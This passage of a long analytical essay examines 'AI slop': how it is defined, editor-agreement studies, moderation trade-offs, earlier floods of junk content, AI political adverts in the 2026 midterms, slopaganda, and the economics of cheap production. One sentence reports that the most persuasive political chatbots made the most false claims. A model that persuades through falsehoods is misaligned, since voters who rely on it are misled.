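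Li and Banks conclude that slop, in images and video, is "audience-contested" AI content that has built-in defects and that platforms help to spread. Unlike the other definitions, theirs accounts for viewers disagreeing about whether something is slop. But because it depends on that disagreement, it gives odd results when nobody objects. A convincing fake that no viewer questions would not be slop, and a video could stop being slop once its critics lost interest.

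The sample shows the range of complaints well, but its counts are a poor measure of how common each one is. Searching for "AI slop" finds people who already use the insult, and three of the six forums exist to collect AI oddities and failures, which probably explains why visual errors came top with 108 posts. People who enjoy such videos, call them "AI spam" or have no name for them rarely appear. No second researcher labelled the posts independently, so nobody knows how closely another reader's counts would have matched. The sample also ends a week after the release of Sora 2, before later video tools removed many of the melting hands.

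### Whether three editors can agree

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 writers, linguists, philosophers and other specialists what makes writing slop. The researchers identified seven faults from their answers: low information density, irrelevance, factual error, bias, poor structure, incoherence and the wrong tone.

They then hired three professional copy-editors to use the list. Each editor read 71 news articles, some written by people and some by AI, and 41 short answers to search queries. The editors first decided whether each text as a whole was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so the researchers could compare their judgements.

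When the editors judged whether a whole text was slop, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. They called about 35% of texts slop, and two people applying the label at random at that rate would agree on about 55% of texts. The three pairs of editors agreed on roughly 49%, 55% and 60%. On the usual measure of agreement, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. They agreed somewhat more on news articles alone.

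They agreed much more about which passages to highlight. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, though even a slight overlap counted. Texts with more highlights were more likely to be labelled slop. The editors seem to have noticed similar faults but differed over how many make a text slop. In news articles, the faults that mattered were padding, irrelevance and tone, while in short answers they were errors and bad structure.

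Software did no better. When the researchers gave three language models the editors' guide, the models called between 3% and 8% of texts slop. GPT-5 caught about one in eight of the texts the editors had labelled slop, and the editors had passed most of the texts it flagged. A simple statistical program that looked only at sentence structure picked the sloppier of two texts about two times in three, while guessing would be right half the time. These were 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but no model can match human judgement on a question where people disagree.

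### Complaints against the word

If trained editors disagree this much, the word may mostly express taste, as D'Isa thinks. He argues that most human work has always been mediocre, citing Roman workshops' copies of Greek statues and the thousands of flawless, forgettable paintings made in nineteenth-century Paris. He writes that critics call it convention when people repeat clichés and corruption when a machine does.

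The word has a class history too. In industrial England, "slop shops" sold cheap ready-made clothes to city workers, according to The Human Playbook's *What Is Slop?*. The shops clothed people who couldn't afford a tailor, though a tailor might have sneered at them. Aidan Walker, who researches internet culture, compares AI slop to Chicken McNuggets, which are cheap, widely enjoyed and sometimes socially useful.

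Taste doesn't explain every objection to slop. The Reddit users who objected to videos of tortured kittens were making a moral complaint, and a volunteer who spends three hours on a fabricated bug report loses that time whatever his taste. The charge of snobbery fits complaints about Shrimp Jesus better than complaints about overloaded inboxes.

A second complaint is that people call any use of AI slop. Béchard thinks this is increasingly common and causes people to miss the minority of AI work worth keeping. D'Isa, whose first language is Italian, used AI to help with the English of his essay and asks whether that makes it slop. Some Reddit users who combined AI with long hours of their own work resented the label for the same reason.

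The word has also spread beyond AI. The Ringer (2025) describes "slop" as an insulting suffix that people attach by feel to anything that seems AI-ish, and Dirt's *Slop as a way of life* (2025) argues that the word is losing precision as it absorbs everything people hate about the internet. Pepi, in *Toward Slop Materialism*, wants to reserve it for generative AI because otherwise it becomes one more term for mass culture. Looser use of the word makes counts of "slop" less informative, and some published counts already include low-quality videos made by people.

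The third complaint is the most serious because it concerns harm. The Institute for Global Politics' *"AI Slop" and the Information Ecosystem* summarises a 2026 workshop at Columbia University, where researchers, journalists and staff from companies including OpenAI and Instagram found the term often counterproductive. Renée DiResta, who had studied the Facebook Pages, told them that a flood of silly AI pictures gives cover to malicious ones. Her example was an image from the White House in January 2026, doctored to darken a Black woman's skin and add tears. Anyone who shares such a picture can dismiss it as a meme. The summary gives her point as "Bad taste is not bad faith," but shoddy content can also do serious harm.

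Harmful content can also look well made. MINT Lab cites a study of about 200 reported misuses of generative AI in which the most common tactics were faking a person's likeness and falsifying evidence, both of which work best when the result is convincing. In a case like Michael Smith's, the word "slop" also draws attention to his songs, which were certainly slop, when his crime was using bots to play them.

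Some opponents of AI also object to the word. In *‘Slop’*, Bjarnason takes up the writer Rob Horning's argument that focusing on slop as an unfortunate by-product makes the spread of AI seem inevitable. On this argument, calling some output slop implies that the rest is fine, so critics who think none of it is fine concede their main point by using the word.

### The defence of carelessness as a test

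Willison and the word's other defenders want that implied contrast, since they object to carelessness and not to AI. Seth Godin, an American marketing writer, applies the same standard to people. In March 2026 he read the first two pages of a 400-page novel whose author boasted of using no AI, and judged it slop. He thinks readers should ask "Who approved this?" instead of who made it.

The writer Cory Doctorow gives the clearest reason why carelessness wrongs someone. As MINT Lab reports it, a person who sends unreviewed AI output to a stranger is trying to get unpaid work out of them, because the stranger has to do the checking that the sender skipped. This explains why an inbox full of slop feels like an imposition even when some of the messages are right. By the same reasoning, the child with the dancing father is excused, because the child imposes only on the father.

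Used this way, the word is neither snobbish nor hostile to all AI, because people who use AI freely can still be careful, and careless people can write slop by hand. This use doesn't answer DiResta's objection, since a skilled forger is very careful. The test is also hard for outsiders to apply. In a small community, a reader can ask the sender a question to see whether they understand what they sent, as curl's team did with bug reports, but nobody can do that with a million videos a day.

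### What a moderator would remove

MINT Lab borrows a useful distinction from the philosophy of pornography between the material, the harm it supposedly does, and the remedy. The word "slop" conflates all three, which causes problems when someone has to decide what to take down. Each definition implies a rule for moderators, though none was meant as one.

| Definition | A moderator would remove | A moderator would leave up |
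|---|---|---|
| Willison: unrequested and unreviewed | An accurate AI article that nobody checked | A fake news video that its maker checked carefully |
| Merriam-Webster: low quality, usually in quantity | Clumsy AI clips, including ones people enjoy | A polished fake |
| Effort: harder to consume than to make | Long AI-written reports, including true ones | The 11-second spider-giraffe |
| Kommers and colleagues: three typical features | Most slick content from a short prompt | AI work that took somebody weeks |
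| Shaib and colleagues: seven faults in text | Padded, off-topic or wrong articles, including human ones | A concise, well-structured article that AI mass-produced |
| Li and Banks: defective and contested | Clips that viewers complain about | Fakes that nobody notices |
| DiResta: intent, behaviour and use | Scams and doctored evidence | Harmless Shrimp Jesus pictures |

Several of these rules need information that a moderator doesn't have, such as whether a maker reviewed an article or how many weeks a film took. Shaib's rule needs only the text, but if moderators agreed no better than her editors, a second moderator would support only about one removal in three. A rule based on complaints is easy to run, but an organised group could use it to remove any creator it disliked.

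Li and Banks found that existing platform rules miss much of what annoys people. Platforms mainly require labels on AI content that looks real enough to deceive, so YouTube doesn't require one on a video of a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. A video of a cartoon cat on a crime spree, posted under a cute-cat hashtag, breaks no rule. Some of the Reddit users had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times and still saw such videos, because the button adjusts a prediction of their tastes and can't exclude a whole category.

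A rule against deception has the opposite strengths. It would allow the cat and do nothing about a crowded feed, but it would cover the Facebook Pages that pretended to sell the carvings and cabins in their pictures. A moderator could also apply it without first working out whether the pictures were AI-generated.

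## Is AI the cause or an amplifier?

Horta Ribeiro's robot-narrated videos over game footage needed no generative AI. If people were already mass-producing junk, AI may be a smaller part of the problem than the word "slop" suggests. People who argue about this tend to make one of three claims:

1. AI created the problem, and without it there would be no flood.
2. AI enlarged a problem that already existed (the amplifier view).
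3. AI changed the kind of problem, because the cost of making an item fell below the small amount that most items can earn (the threshold view).

The claim that AI created the flood of low-quality content is the easiest to test because, if true, there should have been fairly little of it before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

### Floods before ChatGPT

Cheap, poor-quality content was common long before AI. British printers sold ballads and small pamphlets called chapbooks for pennies, and by 1908 about 8,000 five-cent cinemas were running films nonstop, many of them rubbish, as Scientific American recounts. *Flooding The Zone With Shit* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) explains why cheaper distribution helps poor material most. Suppose a good article costs $1,000 to write, a bad one costs $10, and printing and delivering either costs another $10. If distribution becomes free, the good article gets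 1% cheaper and the bad one 50% cheaper.

The same post describes how commercial spam began on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and then moved to email. Academic journals took longer to flood. When they moved to the web, they no longer had page limits. Some publishers then began charging authors for each article instead of charging readers, so they earned more by accepting more papers, and "predatory" journals appeared that would publish almost anything for a fee.

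By 2009, security companies estimated that nearly nine in ten emails were spam. A year earlier, researchers in California had taken over part of a network of hijacked computers to learn what spam earned. They counted 28 sales, worth about $2,700 in total, from 350 million emails. That is less than $8 per million emails, so spam could be profitable only because sending a million cost even less.

Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006, made similar calculations for articles. Its software used search queries and advertising rates to estimate how much an article on each topic would earn over its lifetime. Freelancers wrote the promising ones for about $15 each, many of them for the how-to site eHow. *Wired* reported in 2009 that the company was producing 4,000 articles and videos a day, which would have cost at least $60,000 a day in fees. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi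 Fard, 2025) quotes a *Guardian* figure of 3,000 AI-written local stories a week at News Corp Australia, which is less than Demand Media's reported daily output.

Troll farms, organised groups that post under false identities, were reaching 140 million Americans a month on Facebook in October 2019, according to an internal company report that *MIT Technology Review* published two years later. Groups based mostly in Kosovo and North Macedonia ran the fifteen largest Pages aimed at American Christians. They built these audiences largely by reposting material that had already gone viral, which cost them almost nothing.

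AI therefore did not create the flood of junk content. The threshold view, a narrower claim that might still be true, is that AI created particular kinds of junk that nobody could afford to make before.

### Rankings and payments

The pre-AI cases also support a more specific argument, that the real cause is how platforms rank and pay for content. The best evidence is the end of Demand Media's boom. In February 2011, Google's Panda update began pushing thin, mass-produced pages down its search results. Demand Media's site eHow survived the first round but lost much of its visibility in another that April. The company's shares had begun trading in January and lost more than two-thirds of their value by the end of the year, even though its articles cost as little to write as before.

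The Facebook report supports the same conclusion. Three-quarters of the people the troll farms reached did not follow any of their Pages. They saw the posts because Facebook's algorithm recommended them.

Li and Banks add that the large platforms pay people to post slop while developing the tools that make it, such as Google's video generator Veo 3. They argue that creators who depend on platforms for their income may not be able to afford to refuse these tools.

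Search rankings and ad payments explain well why junk content makes money, but they explain less well why it increased when it did. Google ranked pages and advertisers paid for them both before and after 2022, yet AI's share of new articles went from almost nothing to about half in little more than two years. Something that stays the same can't explain a change by itself, so explaining the timing also requires AI or something else that was new.

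### Whether demand sets the limit

A more sceptical argument holds that extra junk hardly matters, because people consume only as much of it as they want. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes this argument about false news.

They reason that more supply increases consumption only if there was a shortage, and they find no sign of one. False stories were already cheap to make, free to read and far more numerous than anyone could notice, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users sees most of them. These users differ from others in that they seek out such stories, often because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

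AI might make false news more convincing, but it can also make reliable news better. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that the improvement in false news would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to outweigh the improvement in reliable news, because reliable news is so much more common. If 2 of every 100 news items that people read are misleading, doubling the misleading ones adds two items, about as many as a 2% rise in the reliable ones. The researchers also argue that reaching people costs more than making content, and that generative AI does little to lower the cost of reaching them.

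The evidence for this is good where it applies, but it comes mainly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, as the researchers acknowledge. It also concerns false news, which most slop is not, and people who choose where they get their news. Facebook can show slop, such as a crab-shaped Jesus, to someone who never visits a fake news site.

Their reasoning about attention also has a gap. They argue that more misinformation will have little influence because people can attend to only a limited number of things. But that limit applies only to the total. If somebody watches videos for an hour a day, AI clips can still take a larger part of that hour from human makers. The argument is therefore much stronger against worries about people's beliefs than against worries about crowding out.

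### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Elections are a good test, because campaigns have a strong incentive to use whatever works. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote, and concluded that the predicted upheaval from AI had not happened. In their view, politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. They argue that AI had little effect because voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, and nine new ones, in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect on average on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions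 of the candidates.

Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Starting in May, researchers at Wesleyan University kept a running count of political adverts that AI had generated or altered. The May and September figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October figures come from Rahmanan's *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (2026). The last column shows spending per advert.

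| Count published in 2026 | AI adverts found | Spent on them | Average per advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | $610,000 |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | $490,000 |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million | $620,000 |

The count is a minimum, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that more than 70% of the videos had no disclaimer. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, published after the election, Deck (2026) gives a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such adverts that year.

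The last column of the table supports the idea that reaching people is the expensive part. Campaigns spent about half a million dollars or more to show each advert. If filming one with actors would have cost $50,000, AI would have saved about 8% of the total. These adverts are AI propaganda, but campaigns paid to show voters a couple of hundred of them, which is far from a flood.

Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI adverts, according to Deck, and Republicans lost heavily. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat, won his Senate race in Texas although opponents faked him more than almost any other candidate. These results fit the sceptics' view but are weak evidence for it, because a president's party usually loses seats in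 midterm elections and nobody can know how the Texas race would have gone without the fakes.

Experiments are more informative. Rahmanan quotes the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who says that seeing a single political advert shifts people's vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points straight afterwards. Coppock finds no link between how emotional an advert makes people and how well it persuades them, which counts against the theory that AI's lurid inventions are especially persuasive. A shift of 0.75 points could decide a very close race, but that is the effect before it has time to fade and before the other side's adverts counteract it.

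AI adverts don't seem to have an advantage over ordinary ones. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer adverts made by people. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people, influenced opinion as effectively as real recordings (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). If deepfakes are no more persuasive than real recordings, the danger comes mainly from what they can show, such as a candidate saying something he never said.

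Part of the 2023 argument is now out of date. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought it unproven that AI could persuade people by tailoring content to them, and they set aside chatbots that talk with voters as speculative. By December 2025, researchers had found that talking with a politically biased chatbot moved Democrats and Republicans towards the other party's presidential candidate more effectively than political adverts did. Political Wire's *chatbots more effective at swaying voters than ads* (2025) quotes this finding and another, that the most persuasive models made the most false claims. But campaigns still have to get voters to start the conversation, so reaching people remains difficult.

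### AI propaganda that isn't trying to fool anyone

On 1 December 2026, Oxford University Press named "slopaganda" its word of the year. *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (Heaton, 2026) defines it as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and distribute widely online. The word dates from the 1920s, but its present meaning comes from a paper by Klincewicz and colleagues, who call slopaganda a relatively new strategy, distinct from older propaganda and misinformation.

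Much AI slop makes no attempt to look real. Casper Grathwohl, the president of Oxford Languages, gives the example of Canada geese with human hands carrying machine guns along Lake Ontario. During the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian embassy posted a video in which Jesus punches Donald Trump and sends him to hell. In theory, such images attach a lasting feeling to a person or a country even if nobody believes the events happened.

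This weakens the demand argument, because studies of how much false news people read don't count cartoons of armed geese. People may also have a much larger appetite for political jokes than for fake news reports. But the theory lacks evidence that the feelings last or change what people do. Coppock found that stronger emotions don't make an advert more persuasive, which suggests caution. Klincewicz and colleagues argue from cognitive science and recent cases, and don't measure the effect on an audience. Heaton reports that use of the word rose by 1,300% in a year, but that measures how much people talked about AI propaganda, which they would do whether or not it worked.

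*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will begin to doubt real footage, which would let politicians dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that politicians could already do this, and that Donald Trump did when he questioned the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of him boasting about groping women. They think the success of such a denial depends mostly on how much people already trust the politician. That seems right for a famous politician with loyal supporters, but it may be less true when a passer-by films a stranger, because viewers have no prior opinion of the person in the footage.

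### When an item becomes worth making

The threshold view starts with the maker's finances. Suppose an article costs $5 to produce by hand and $0.02 with AI, and the maker cares only about money.

| What the article should earn | By hand, at $5 | With AI, at $0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | Worth making, $3 profit | Worth making, $7.98 profit |
| $0.50 | Not worth making, $4.50 loss | Worth making, $0.48 profit |
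| Nothing | Not worth making | Not worth making |

The article that earns $8 fits the amplifier view, because somebody would have made it anyway and AI only made it more profitable. The article that earns $0.50 fits the threshold view, because nobody would write it by hand and it would not exist without AI. It would not exist without payment either, since nobody would spend even two cents making an article that earns nothing.

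The effect of AI therefore depends on how many possible articles would earn between $0.02 and $5. Demand Media's software in effect searched for topics that would earn more than about $15, and it found enough for 4,000 items a day. Far more topics would probably have earned less. *Why Slop Matters* argues that there is a vast range of things some small audience would like. Simon, Altay and Mercier would say false news is different, because people who want it can already find all they want. Both could be right about different kinds of content.

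Suppose a platform shares a fixed fund of $1 million a month among makers, however many there are, and people keep adding items until the average one earns only what it costs to make. If an item costs $5, the fund supports 200,000 items a month. If it costs $0.02, the fund supports 50 million. The number of items is the fund divided by the cost per item, so halving the fund reduces the number of items as much as doubling the cost does.

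*After One-Click Video* cites a well-known creator whose pay fell in 2022 from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5 cents because more people were sharing the same fund. The paper also simulates a free video platform for a year, changing only how much people produce. The platform stays stable at the old level of production, but at a hundred times that level, users and advertising income decline while costs keep rising. The simulation assumes that viewers' attention is the platform's only guide to quality, so it doesn't show whether a real platform would find another guide in time.

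The table doesn't account for the many people who post without being paid. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms (2026)* models a platform where creators want attention for its own sake, for influence or for their careers, and adds payments only later. A hobbyist who values an audience of ten at five cents will make an item if it costs two cents, but not if it costs $5. The same is true of a government that wants to provoke its enemies. People need some reward for making an item, and money is just the one that a platform controls.

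The increase in content required both cheap production and a reward, and the question of which one caused it has no single answer. A fire needs both oxygen and a match, and an investigator usually blames the match because the oxygen was already there. By the same reasoning, AI caused the increase, since payments came first. But a platform can change what it pays for and promotes, and it can't make AI more expensive, so it makes sense for the platform to treat payments as the cause. A legislator who can tax or restrict AI tools might reasonably treat AI as the cause.

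### Effort as a sign that somebody is serious

Payments can't explain every effect of making writing easier to produce. Before AI, readers could take a long, polished letter as a sign that its sender was serious or able, even before judging its content, because it had taken an hour to write. Economists call this a costly signal. It works as long as people who aren't serious, or aren't able, find it harder to send than people who are.

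Job applications offer the best evidence of what happens when writing no longer takes effort. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but not after chatbots arrived. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

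The fall in the value of tailored applications was observed, while the hiring percentages depend on the model. That fall alone is good evidence that AI did something new, since employers had not started paying people to apply.

Clumsy writing also served as a warning. People learned to distrust emails full of spelling mistakes, and editors could reject a garbled manuscript after a paragraph. *Why Slop Matters* lists superficial competence as one of the marks of slop, and that competence removes the warning. Some of the clumsiness was deliberate. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that email scammers told absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes so that only the most gullible people would answer, because handling replies took time. A chatbot can now handle the replies, so a scammer can write a believable email that many more people will answer.

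Most junk used to be copied. Spammers sent the same message to millions, and the Facebook troll farms reposted old hits, so software filters could look for duplicates. AI can produce a new item almost as cheaply as copying an old one. This is probably the clearest case of AI changing the problem rather than amplifying it, and it has little to do with payment policies. But filters can still use other signals, such as who is sending an item and how often.

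*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) models creators who choose how much effort to put in and audiences who choose whether to be selective. If being selective takes too much effort, audiences stop, careful creators lose their reward, and both groups settle into a state where low-quality work dominates. According to the paper, generative AI may push towards this state by making it harder to tell good work from bad, but testing this will require data from real platforms.

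### What each view predicts

The three claims give different forecasts, which is useful because history can't settle everything.

| If... | AI created the problem | AI enlarged an older problem | AI changed the kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stop | Slop stays about as common, because it is still nearly free to make | AI slop and human-made junk both fall sharply | Slop made for money collapses, but unpaid propaganda, hobby clips and mass messages stay above their 2021 level |
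| AI models improve | Slop keeps growing everywhere | People publish more, but the audience for it hardly grows | Output jumps in media that are still expensive, such as long films |
| Detection improves | The flood falls back to its 2021 level | Human-made junk takes the place of AI junk | Slop holds out until platforms catch nearly all of it |

If a platform halves what it pays, an AI article that earned $0.50 now earns $0.25, which is still more than twelve times its cost. An article that a person wrote for $5 now earns $4 instead of $8, so the writer stops. A moderate cut in payments would therefore remove human work first and leave most of the slop. Payment cuts alone would have to exceed 96% to make the AI article unprofitable.

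If a platform catches 90% of AI articles before they earn anything, the average one still brings in $0.05, more than twice what it cost. The maker loses money only if the catch rate passes 96%. Unlike a cut in payments, good detection doesn't reduce the human writer's $8, except when it flags human work by mistake. Platforms can also raise the maker's loss on each caught article above two cents, for example by closing every account that belongs to the same owner. A small charge for each upload would work as well, and at $0.50 or more it would stop AI articles entirely, but human makers would have to pay it too.

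The effect of better models is harder to predict, because they change quality as well as cost. If an AI article becomes good enough to earn $8, many readers would stop calling it slop, but it would still be mass-produced, and human writers would face more competition. The amplifier view fits this case poorly, because older floods of content consisted mostly of bad work, and audiences could learn to look elsewhere.

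The end of curl's rewards doesn't settle what happens when payments stop, because the project changed its reporting system at the same time. A platform could run a cleaner test by ending payments for one kind of video in a few countries and keeping them in similar ones. If the amplifier view is right, both AI clips and human-made junk should become less common where payments ended. If the threshold view is right, a good share of the AI clips should still be appearing there a year later, because the people posting them would do so without being paid.
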